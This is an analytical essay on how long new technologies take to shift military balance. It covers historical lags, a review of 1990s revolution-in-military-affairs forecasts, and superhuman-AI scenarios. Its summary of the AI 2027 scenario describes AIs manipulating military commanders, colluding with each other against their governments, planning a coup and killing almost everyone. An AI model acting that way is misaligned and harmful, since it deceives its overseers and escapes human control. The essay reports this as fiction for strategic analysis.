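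The theory also predicts that a country gains more from a technology like electricity if it has a strong industry to supply equipment and trained people. Before the First World War, Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines but fell far behind in military communications because its electrical industry was weak. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones. German commanders could read detailed Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men. If AI works the same way, a broad supply of ordinary AI engineers will matter more to an armed force than a few top researchers.

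Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s and calculate that, if it follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects could take until around the 2050s to arrive. That date is late partly because they count a transformation as complete only when a technology has spread across a wide range of military uses. A single use can alter a war long before then. They quote a naval history in which radio intelligence ranks as the most important single factor in the defeat of German submarines in 1914–18, within thirty years of Hertz's demonstration.

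They also acknowledge that one case is not conclusive, and they cite some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies raise productivity sooner than older ones did. Experts at the time could not foresee what electricity would do. Popular writers expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who pioneered the use of electricity at sea, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", the same year that navies began using it in war.

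### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become harder to copy. If so, the four-year leads of the past might last longer today. Imperial Germany was soon able to build a battleship comparable to the *Dreadnought*. China had far better access to foreign technology than Germany did, and used cyber espionage extensively, yet in 2019 it was still struggling to match American fighters.

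The brothers' explanation, given in the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), is that blueprints leave out much of what experienced workers know. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and a slight impurity in a turbine blade can destroy an engine. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. Westwick reports that Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's Skunk Works, said the Soviets could not have built the SR-71 spy plane even with its blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld the titanium.

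This argument is more convincing for jet engines than for cheap weapons. Small drones made from commercial parts avoid most of the complexity that makes a fighter engine hard to imitate. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded and that basic countermeasures greatly limited what current drones could do. The war in Ukraine has since made that judgement look badly wrong. Pruet and colleagues cite the war as a case in which unmanned systems and digital operations undermined assumptions about whether large weapons can survive.

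### Do the old lags apply to AI?

Five cases are weak evidence of how long AI will take to change the military balance. If AI's lag came from the same distribution as the other five, it would be equally likely to hold any rank among the six, from shortest to longest. It would therefore have a one-in-six chance of being shorter than the bomb's six years and the same chance of being longer than the railways' 41.

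Historians also tend to choose famous successes. A technology that armed forces tried and abandoned has no date of first effect, so it never appears in a table like the one above. Leaving out these failures makes change look more certain than it was. Such tables can also miss slow successes. Ding and Dafoe point out that a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, does not mention electricity. Correcting either omission would make AI's military effects look slower or less certain.

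The lag may be shorter for AI because it spreads as software. Much of the delay in the older cases came from laying track, building ships and rewiring factories. An air force that already has suitable drones could load a better AI model onto thousands of them in a day.

Rivals can copy software just as quickly. The Gillis' argument depends on knowledge that isn't in the blueprints, but a stolen AI model will work much as well for the thief as for its maker if the thief has enough chips. The thief may still lack the skill to train the next version. As early as 1994, Krepinevich expected cheap information technology to lower the barriers for competitors. So AI could affect the balance sooner than tanks did and give the leader less time to benefit.

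AI might also do some of the adoption work. Pruet and colleagues observe that the need for human researchers has set the pace of military science until now, and human officers have similarly set the pace of doctrine. An AI system could propose new ways of fighting, try them in thousands of simulated battles, write the code that connects new software to old radios, and train crews. CSET's essay cites carrier aviation to show that armed forces can do some of this thinking and experimenting before the hardware is ready.

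The usual reply is that people, factories and testing still limit how fast change can happen. The historical cases support this, because the obstacle was often not a lack of intelligence. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, largely because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. At Lockheed, engineers trained in aerodynamics resisted stealth designs until managers put radar experts in charge. Better advice might have helped the reformers, but someone with authority still had to overrule the people who stood to lose from the change.

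People also need time to learn how far to trust a machine. Around 2020, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues wrote in *Policy Roundtable* that military AI could fail for lack of integration with older equipment, with its human operators, or between organisations that use different systems. Models have improved enormously since then, so the software itself is less of an obstacle, but a commander who has never used it in exercises still has no basis for deciding when to rely on it.

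Manufacturing was a constraint even after the design was finished. Lockheed and Northrop had to build stealth aircraft to unprecedented tolerances, using radar-absorbing materials whose properties changed with temperature and humidity. Designers and machinists worked in the same building so the machinists could immediately say when a part was impossible to make. The Gillis wrote in War on the Rocks that modern weapons need years of development and exhaustive testing because tiny flaws can make the whole system fail. AI may find these flaws sooner, but engineers still have to run an engine long enough for them to appear.

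Simulated battles are also limited, because their results depend on what the designers assume about combat. For example, if the generals of 1861 had built a simulation, it would probably have shown the massed attack to be the best tactic.

None of these constraints imposes a fixed delay. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914, and by the end of the war its factories were building 30,000 a year. Krepinevich lists the intensity of competition among the factors that determine how long a transition takes, and the United States built the atomic bomb during a world war. A crisis over Taiwan could also shorten the lag for AI, although it would push both sides to hurry.

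A lag as short as the atomic bomb's is most plausible for AI that fits into an existing unit, such as a tool that finds software flaws for military hackers who already know how to exploit them. AI that directs the ships, aircraft and missiles of several services as one force would have a longer lag, much closer to the aircraft carrier's, because admirals and generals would have to give up some control over their own forces before it could work.

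## How accurate were the 1990s forecasts of a revolution in warfare?

In the 1990s, American strategists and their critics tried to forecast how cheap computing would change war, and many of them chose 2020 as their target year. They were good at predicting which machines would exist, but much worse at predicting how those machines would affect American power. Their record is probably the best available check on today's forecasts about AI, because they too were predicting the military effects of a fast-improving information technology, and enough time has passed to judge their accuracy.

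### What the forecasters expected

Soviet theorists had expected since the 1970s that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would bring about a major change in warfare, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, a retrospective from the Washington defence think tank CSBA. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, asked Krepinevich, then an Army officer on his staff, to find out whether the theorists were right.

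Krepinevich concluded in July 1992 that a revolution in warfare was under way. He thought it was in its early stages and could take another one or two decades, which would put its end between 2002 and 2012, though he also wrote that the pace was unclear. He thought forces that completed the change might be ten times as capable as those of the recent past. He compared the United States to armies in the early 1920s, which had tanks and aircraft but few ideas about how to use them together.

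Marshall allowed more time. In May 1995 he told a Senate committee that his office was investigating whether a revolution would transform war over the next twenty to fifty years, or between 2015 and 2045. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* (1995) reports that he described a revolution in which armies would mostly destroy each other at long range instead of closing to fight, and winning the contest for information early might matter as much as winning control of the air had since the 1930s.

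The boldest forecasts came from Admiral William Owens, the second-highest-ranking American officer. In 1994 he asked listeners to imagine a commander who could see everything relevant on a battlefield 200 miles long and 200 miles wide, The Roanoke Times reported. In his introduction to *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, edited by Libicki and Johnson (1995), he predicted a growing gap between American forces and any opponent in their understanding of "everything of military significance". He wrote that if the Pentagon hurried, it could complete the transition early in the 21st century, years or perhaps decades before any other country.

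Critics replied that war always involves confusion. Owens (1996), in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems*, denied promising omniscience. He argued that only relative confusion matters, and that a side would win if it made itself significantly less confused than its opponent.

The sceptics made two different arguments. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, argued in a 1998 article that deadlier weapons are mainly a danger to troops who make mistakes. Soldiers who disperse, use cover and coordinate their movements can survive them, so the outcome of a war would still depend heavily on skill. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution doubted that the technology would improve as fast as some advocates of the revolution expected. Advocates often cited Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and some assumed that rockets and ground vehicles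 were beginning to improve at a similar pace. O'Hanlon saw little evidence of this in engines or armour.

The argument was partly about money. According to Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia*, advocates wanted to spend more on preparing for an uncertain future and less on keeping forces abroad or ready for immediate crises.

### Did the technology appear?

Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, made the most systematic check of these forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described military technology in 2020 and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book O'Hanlon published in 2000, the findings of an Army project called Army After Next, and a 1991 adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They took 81 statements from these works, including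 that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets and that tanks would fire laser-guided rounds.

Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields, producing 637 scores. Most scores were either true or false, but the experts could also give partial credit. When the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even as an experiment.

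The average score was 76 per cent. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81 per cent) were at least half true, and 89 per cent pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and was still active. In a 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti still put the accuracy of such forecasts at 76 per cent or better, depending on the definition.

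Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical effects:

| Technology | Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | Information | 95% |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Information | 94% |
| Command and control | Information | 81% |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | Physical | 75% |
| Protection | Physical | 67% |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | Physical | 66% |
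| Weapons for targets in direct view | Physical | 50% |

The 38 information statements averaged 87 per cent and the 43 physical ones 65 per cent, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar pattern. Its author suggested that computing was easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Weapons aimed at visible targets scored low partly because the forecasters contradicted each other. O'Hanlon said no aircraft would carry laser weapons or electromagnetic guns, while others said some would, and at most one side of each disagreement could be right.

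A statement about 2020 earned full marks whether the device it described appeared in 1998 or 2019, so the 76 per cent score for technology doesn't show that forecasters can date a technology to within a few years. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that tested dates directly. It counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast interval, or six years either way for a twenty-year forecast. Only 14 per cent of forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead passed. The two studies used different forecasts, but the 14 per cent figure is more relevant to predicting when AI will shift the military balance.

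The study also left out the most disputed claims. Kott and Perconti excluded all strategic questions. They left out Krepinevich's 1992 assessment because it gave no definite year, and Biddle's article because it made few specific predictions about technology. They reworded "might be available if research goes well" as "will be available", which removed the forecasters' doubts. They also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, an omission they call serious.

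A different Army forecast shows how much that omission can matter. In 1992 the National Research Council published STAR21, a study of the technologies important to ground warfare in the next century. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, asked the Army's senior scientists to grade it. Across 104 topics, the verdicts divided about evenly among right, too optimistic, wrong and missed, and the overall grade was about a C. The worst miss was the World Wide Web, which belongs to information technology, where Kott and Perconti found forecasters strongest. Predictions about computing may have scored so well partly because missed developments did not count against them.

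Some predictions underestimated progress in computing. In 1995 Air & Space Forces Magazine repeated a forecast from Los Alamos National Laboratory that the weapons of the 2030s would be about as intelligent as chickens.

### O'Hanlon grades his own forecast

In his 2000 book, O'Hanlon divided military technology into 29 types and forecast how far each would advance by 2020, using basic physics, the research literature and conversations with experts at the weapons laboratories. "Moderate" progress meant an improvement of at most a few tens of per cent, and "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 per cent. "Revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously could not even attempt. O'Hanlon reviewed these forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018).

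| Rating in 2000 | Number of technologies | O'Hanlon's verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 (computer hardware and software) | Both correct |
| High | 8 | None correct: 7 lowered to moderate, and robotics raised to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 correct: radar and missiles raised to high |

O'Hanlon judged that he had been right about 19 of the 29 technologies. His general claim also held up, since O'Hanlon (2018) found revolutionary change only in computers and robotics, and none in the other 26 technologies. For example, some enthusiasts in the 1990s had expected new sensors to make submarines easy to detect. O'Hanlon argued that light and radio waves travel poorly through seawater and that sonar was already a mature technology. In 2006 a Chinese submarine came within about five miles of an American aircraft carrier and was not detected until it surfaced.

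Getting 19 forecasts right is not very impressive. A forecaster who rated every technology "moderate" would have got 24 right, but would have missed computers and robotics, the two fields that changed war most. A simple count gives a correct forecast about fuel the same weight as one about software.

O'Hanlon thinks he underrated robotics because he looked at technologies one at a time. Processors got smaller, sensors got better and aircraft gained endurance, but the armed drone came from combining these advances, which the hunt for al-Qaeda gave American forces an urgent reason to do. He also failed to foresee how vulnerable computers would make the forces that relied on them, which he calls possibly the most consequential development of the period. Owens, on the other side of the debate, made a similar mistake in 1996, when he wrote that military computers and communications were becoming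 harder to attack and that the trend favoured the defence, partly because fibre-optic cable is difficult to tap.

### Did it change how wars were fought, and who won them?

The table scores each war on three questions: whether the predicted devices existed, whether they changed how armies fought, and whether that change affected who won. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next.

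| War | Did the technology appear? | Did it change the fighting? | Did it change who won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | In part | Somewhat | Probably not |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Yes | Yes, especially from the air | Probably not |
| Iraq after the invasion | Yes | Much less | It did not bring a quick victory |
| Ukraine since 2022 | Yes, on both sides | Yes | Possibly, by helping the weaker side hold out |

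The last column is the least certain, because it means imagining the same war without the technology.

The Gulf War cannot count as a success for the forecasts, since it came before most of them and helped inspire them. Only 7 per cent of the bombs in the air campaign were precision-guided. Echevarria (1992) pointed out that B-52 bombers from the 1950s made vital contributions, that the coalition struggled to tell which targets it had destroyed, and that Iraq's primitive Scud missile launchers escaped detection. The coalition would almost certainly have beaten Iraq with older weapons, though probably with heavier losses. Biddle attributed the coalition's very low losses to its use of advanced weapons against badly trained troops who failed to dig in properly or arrange adequate warning of attacks. He argued that neither the weapons nor the Iraqi mistakes alone would have kept losses so low.

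By 2003 the technology had clearly arrived. Krepinevich reported in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology) that about 70 per cent of the bombs dropped on Iraq that year were guided. In 1991 American planners took several days to draw up a list of targets, and the Navy's copy had to be flown to the carriers. In 2003, when Baghdad fell in three weeks, American forces could strike some targets within hours or even minutes of finding them.

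But Krepinevich did not think this proved that the revolution had happened. Iraq fought with old tanks and no air support, and he doubted that its army could have matched Germany's in 1940. The method used in Afghanistan in 2001, where small teams on the ground directed air strikes to devastating effect, was also not entirely new. In 1972, a small number of American advisers had used air power to help stop a major offensive by the much stronger North Vietnamese army.

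The insurgency that followed the invasion was a harder test of Owens's forecast. American forces had drones, satellites and guided bombs, but they fought in Iraq for years and did not withdraw until 2011. A camera could show a street in detail but not which person on it was planning to plant a bomb. Owens had considered this objection in 1995, when he complained that critics who mentioned guerrilla war or terrorism seldom explained how these would defeat his system.

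Krepinevich had explained it three years earlier. His 1992 assessment describes a "streetfighter state" that avoids open battle, hides its forces among civilians and, if invaded, turns to insurgency and terrorism to prolong the war and increase casualties. He thought this was probably a worst case. The description was a better guide to Iraq after 2003 than any of his predictions about information networks.

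The war in Ukraine is closer to what Marshall described, because both states have large armies with modern weapons. Drones watch the front and strike vehicles well behind it, so troops disperse, hide and move in small groups. Marshall's forecast that armies would do most of their killing from a distance looks accurate here. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* accepts that drones have transformed the battlefield but calls the change evolutionary, and doubts that technology alone will produce the victories that would make it a revolution.

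Owens's forecast was less accurate. He expected one side to see far more than the other, but in Ukraine both sides can see a great deal. The front line moved little in 2023 despite the widespread use of drones. Surveillance also didn't reliably reveal intentions, and Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 came as a surprise. MIT Technology Review (2001) had anticipated part of the problem with a comparison to financial traders, who look at the same nearly perfect data and still reach opposite conclusions about what to do.

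Cheap drones may have changed the outcome of the war by helping Ukraine avoid defeat by a larger opponent. Western weapons, Russian mistakes and Ukrainian morale mattered too, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of the drones. If drones did change the outcome, that would contradict Owens's expectation that the richest and most advanced military would gain most.

### Why good technology forecasts can produce a bad forecast of the balance

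A forecast of the military balance depends on several technology forecasts all being right. Long-range precision strike, for example, needs a sensor to find the target, a network to pass on its position and a missile to reach it. The averages that Kott and Perconti found would give the sensor and network forecasts each an 87 per cent chance of being right, and the missile forecast 65 per cent. If the three are independent, all of them will be right only 49 per cent of the time. If there is then an even chance that the rival neither copies nor counters the system, the probability of a lasting advantage drops to about 25 per cent. The even chance is an assumption, but almost any reasonable figure would make the final forecast much less likely to be right than the forecasts it depends on.

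The parts of a system can also exist for years before anyone can make them work together. In 2009 the US Army cancelled its Future Combat System, a planned family of light vehicles, robots and sensors joined by a network. Kott (2019) argues in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that forecasters should have known in the 1990s that the necessary technology was still decades away. That failure is consistent with his finding of 76 per cent accuracy, because his study gave a forecast full marks for a single qualified system anywhere in the developed world.

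That scoring rule also doesn't account for who owns the technology, and the military balance may not change if both sides get it. In 1992, Krepinevich thought a long-term American monopoly was impractical and expected that China, France and Russia might become full competitors within twenty years. His prediction was more cautious than that of Owens, who expected an American lead of perhaps decades. O'Hanlon's 2018 observation that China had the resources to compete with Western militaries in innovation supports Krepinevich's view.

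Some forecasters also had reasons to be optimistic. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, attributes American optimism partly to a "can-do" military culture and partly to programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. Owens gave his date as part of an argument about budgets, saying the revolution would come early in the century if the Pentagon chose to accelerate it. Forecasters who make a date conditional on a decision they are trying to influence can always blame a late result on the people who decided otherwise.

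### Were the forecasts right but early?

Krepinevich made the best case, in 2003, that the forecasters were right about the revolution but expected it too early. He argued that American forces had shown what they could do only against weak, old-fashioned opponents. The real test would be a war against a state with enough missiles, mines and submarines to keep them away, by destroying the airfields and ports they needed and attacking ships near its coast. In a 2002 exercise, a force playing a minor power with such weapons damaged or destroyed more than a dozen ships in an American battle group.

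But supporters can make the same defence after every war. The National Interest's *Nothing New* objects that people have repackaged the argument countless times since 1991, changing only the technology. Marshall's range runs until 2045, so no war so far could have proved his date wrong.

Krepinevich's assessment is a better starting point for a test, because he wrote that as of 1992 nobody had seen an event that clearly demonstrated a revolution had taken place, as the fall of France in 1940 and the Battle of the Coral Sea had done. The one or two decades in his forecast ended in 2012 without such an event between major powers. Major powers also fought no war with each other in that time, so his date went untested, as aircraft carriers did in the 1930s.

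To make "right but early" a testable claim, a forecaster would have to name the war, the two opponents, a deadline and a result that would show the forecast was wrong. Owens could have said, for instance, that by 2010 an American force with his network would defeat an equally large and well-trained force without it, even if the opponent could hide, jam signals and attack the network. Exercises could test that without a war. The organisers would run the same campaign many times, with and without the network, and let the opposing commander use any tactic. If the network still made no difference to who won by the 2010 deadline, the forecast would have failed.

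The forecaster would also have to say beforehand how much delay to allow. A prediction that a change will come in ten years, or twenty at most, can be proved wrong. Without a limit, the forecaster can say that any failed prediction was merely early, and such an error is dangerous for a military that acted on the date. An army that scrapped its tanks in 2005 because it expected a network to replace them soon would have had to fight without either until the network worked.

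## What do scenarios of superhuman AI by the late 2020s assume about military power?

In three widely read scenarios, superhuman AI arrives by about 2030 unless governments slow it down. All three also describe what would happen to armed forces. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story with two endings, one in which the United States races ahead and one in which it slows down. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a treaty.

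| Scenario | Superintelligence | First military effect | New weapons appear | Lag after superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | By about 2030 | No exact date | No exact date | A few years at most |
| Race ending | December 2027 | February 2027 (hacking) | By 2029 | One to two years |
| Slowdown ending | April 2028 | February 2027 (hacking) | May 2028 | About one month |
| Plan A | 2040, delayed from 2030 | The treaty aims to prevent one | The treaty aims to prevent an arms race | Does not apply |

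The lags in these scenarios are far shorter than the median of 26 years in the historical cases. The comparison is a little unfair, because the historical lags are counted from a technology's invention, whereas armed forces will have used weaker AI for years by the time superintelligence arrives. Even so, the scenarios leave only months for work that has usually taken a decade or more.

### What is a lead of a few months worth?

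In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI was plausible by 2027. In his scenario, automated researchers would then improve AI quickly enough to produce superintelligence by the end of the decade, and superintelligence would speed up weapons research. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes the essay as widely read in policy circles.

Aschenbrenner's main comparison was with the Gulf War. As 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI* summarizes it, the United States beat Iraq with a smaller ground force because it had guided weapons, stealth aircraft and other advanced technology. A lead of two or three months could be just as decisive once superintelligence is involved.

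The American lead over Iraq had taken far longer than three months to build. For the comparison to work, AI has to turn a few months into many years of ordinary progress:

technology gap = lead in capability × speed-up in weapons development

If AI made weapons development ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and the seven-month lead that the AI Futures Project estimated in mid-2026 would equal almost six. For a three-month lead to become a 20-year gap, AI would have to make weapons development, including tests and trials, 80 times faster. The gap would last as long as the rival stayed three months behind.

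The Gulf War may also make such a technological gap look more decisive than it is, because the coalition would probably have won with older weapons and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

In a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, tried to imagine a 20-year lead in military technology. He described swarms of small attack drones, trucks serving as drone carriers, self-aiming guns and propaganda tailored to each person. He thought infantry would do badly against the swarms because even a good shot would probably hit at most one drone before the rest arrived.

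Much of this came true in Ukraine within five years. Kokotajlo had budgeted $10,000 for an attack drone, but Ukrainian ones cost less than $1,000. By early 2025, drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides, according to the chairman of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee. Ukraine also used explosive drone boats to drive Russia's Black Sea Fleet into hiding. But both sides had large numbers of drones, so the war didn't show what a 20-year lead in them would do.

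A reader of the post pointed out that the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, despite seeming to have leads of that size. The reply was that a superpower had supplied the insurgents, who were fully up to date in some of the areas that mattered most, and that those wars were mainly contests for people's loyalty. If that is right, a state with a 20-year lead in most technologies could still lose to a rival that has kept up in the few that decide the war.

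### From automated research to a million robots a month

In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain competes with the fictional Chinese company DeepCent. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo said in an interview at the time that AI would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". He and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. They also thought the progress described for 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, superintelligence would arrive in 2031.

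The first military effect comes from hacking in February 2027, ten months before superintelligence. OpenBrain's model is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, which the Pentagon considers a critical advantage. China steals the model the same month. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because China has disconnected its main AI site from outside networks.

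By March, OpenBrain has automated coding. It runs 200,000 copies of its next model, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Its research on AI methods becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. In September that research is 50 times as fast and DeepCent is two months behind. Superintelligence follows in December.

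In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI persuades American commanders in 2028 that China is developing terrifying weapons, and promises that within a few months it can supply weapons to resist them. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments waive regulations in special economic zones, where AI directs human workers to build factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, though most of the new capacity goes toward expanding production further.

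By 2029 both sides have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt them, better interceptors, and nuclear missiles that are harder to intercept. The two sides then agree to stop the build-up and replace their AIs with a single jointly designed one. The two AIs have made this bargain in their own interests, and their successor kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down its most dangerous model and loses its lead. The American government makes up for this by giving OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, five times as much as China has. The United States starts converting factories in February 2028, two months before it has superintelligence, so the first robots built for war can appear in May. The two countries make a deal in July. In 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the American and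 Chinese AIs planned together.

Neither ending of AI 2027 contains a war between the United States and China or a disarming nuclear strike. In the race ending, a lead of two or three months leaves both countries heavily armed. In the slowdown ending, the United States prevails because China's own AI betrays it. So even the best-known story of a short AI lead does not show the leader winning by force. Both outcomes depend most on whether each government controls its AI.

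Reorganisation is also very easy in the story. In late 2026, bureaucracy and purchasing rules slow the Pentagon's adoption of OpenBrain's models. About eighteen months later, senior officers overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of military decisions and put AI throughout their forces. In the earlier illustrative example, reorganisation took two years even with AI's help. Such fast reorganisation is probably the least realistic step in the story, given how long armed forces have taken to reorganise in the past.

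In August 2026, the group also estimated that AI progress since April 2025 had been 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, superintelligence would arrive between about March 2028 and January 2029.

### The bomber factory

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario, defends this pace by comparing it with American industry in the Second World War. His main example in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) is Willow Run, a bomber factory that the government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour.

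Alexander attributes this speed to nearly unlimited money, strong government support, talented managers and Ford's experience of building and staffing factories. He expects superintelligence to have all four. Investors would supply the money, and competition with China would secure the government's support. He argues that if full automation meant 50 per cent annual growth and half-hearted automation meant 25 per cent, delaying by more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide". The AI would supply the talent, and its owner could buy the factories, since in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined.

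The scenario then shortens the three years to about one, on the grounds that a superintelligence should be able to outdo the bureaucrats of the 1940s. Alexander says he is sceptical of this step but has only vague reasons to set against his colleagues' research.

Willow Run is good evidence that a rich country can move quickly from a finished design to mass production. But the B-24 bomber first flew in December 1939, before Ford was involved, so the three years leave out most of its design time. Ford completed its first bombers in the autumn of 1942 and did not reach one an hour until 1944. In between, the factory struggled to keep enough workers, and the Army kept changing the design. A superintelligence would probably plan production better than Ford did, but it would be making a machine that nobody had built before. Each flaw found in testing could mean changing the factory's tools.

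The projected growth in robot production depends heavily on converting existing factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. They also expect a fully robotic economy to double in size in about a year, partly because a modern car factory already produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. At that rate, going from 100,000 robots a month to a million would take more than three years. Reaching a million a month within months would require converting nearly all the country's car factories, or building several robots with the capacity that used to make one car. The second is conceivable because a humanoid robot weighs much less than a car, but each robot also needs dozens of precise motors and gears that car factories do not make.

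### The argument from a short lead to a decisive advantage

The claim that a lead of a few months could let one great power disarm another depends on six premises:

1. Automated AI research produces superintelligence within about a year.
2. The rival cannot catch up in that time by copying or stealing.
3. Superintelligence turns the lead into years of progress in weapons technology.
4. The leader can produce the weapons in quantity before its rival does.
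5. The rival's defences fail, including its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
6. The leader is willing to use its advantage, or to make a threat that the rival believes.

The usual objection to the fast takeoff is that research needs computing power as well as ideas. Alexander accepts that this slows progress but doubts that it prevents a takeoff, because faster thinking should help even with a fixed number of chips. The group asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra computing power, and most expected to be somewhat faster. Their answers are weak evidence for a one-year takeoff, since they were guessing about assistants they didn't have. METR's later measurements at Anthropic are better evidence that AI speeds up research, though they do not show that the speed-up will reach a factor of 50.

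Alexander argues that rivals will not catch up by copying, partly because they get similar models only after a delay. In 2025 the best freely available models were a year or two behind the leading companies' models. If takeoff lasts only about a year, everyone else will finish it with models like those the leaders had around its start. Theft is harder to rule out as a way to catch up. In the scenario, China steals a model but falls behind again because it has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, while American companies have 70 per cent. A second theft, later in the takeoff, could have erased most of the American lead.

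In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He argues that if AI can cure cancer by 2029 and cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to put air filters and virus sensors in buildings.

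Buterin roughly estimates that better air quality could cut the spread of an engineered disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading. In cybersecurity, he thinks the advantage eventually goes to the defender. An attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws, but software developers with similar tools could find them first. He also points out that imperfect defences could deter an attack if they made it likely to fail in part, just as an attacker can be deterred when it cannot be sure of destroying every missile submarine.

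Buterin is writing about an AI that attacks humanity, but his argument applies at least as well to China facing the United States, because a great power would have its own advanced AI, factories and scientists. The argument is less convincing when time is short, since installing filters in every building in a country takes much longer than designing one. Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic on a short timeline. He also writes that defence is unrealistic when one side gets very far ahead. The remaining disagreement is about whether a lead of a few months counts as "very far".

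The group's later work takes the opposite view of biology. A passage of *AI 2040* quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes bioweapons as "very offense dominant". It recommends substantial defences but treats stopping anyone from making the weapons as strongly preferable. On hacking, the group's story partly supports Buterin. In the slowdown ending, neither side can do much damage to the other once both have extreme security and equally good AI.

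Nuclear retaliation gets the least attention. In AI 2027, American officials wonder in August 2027 whether AI could undermine deterrence. By 2029 both sides have better missiles and better interceptors, but nobody finds out which work better. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile launchers, improving missile defence and sending tiny drones to sabotage weapons. But China would have its own AI to help hide and protect its arsenal.

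Alexander recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had nuclear weapons. The American government did not attack, and a future one with a lead in AI might show similar restraint. But Alexander thinks superintelligence could offer a way to overthrow a rival government without bloodshed, which nuclear weapons could not. Leaders who would never order the deaths of millions might find that much easier to justify.

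### Why a rival might attack first

A state that expects to lose its ability to defend itself has a reason to act while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this incentive and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. In this theory, each state would hold back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it would expect rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with spies and hidden cyberattacks at first, and in the extreme case with missile strikes on its data centres.

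Alexander describes the same incentive from the weaker side. If the United States were going to reach superintelligence three months before China, Chinese leaders might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic, such as bombing American data centres. He thinks their fear could also make a deal possible. In *AI 2027*, China asks for a deal, but the United States refuses because it is winning.

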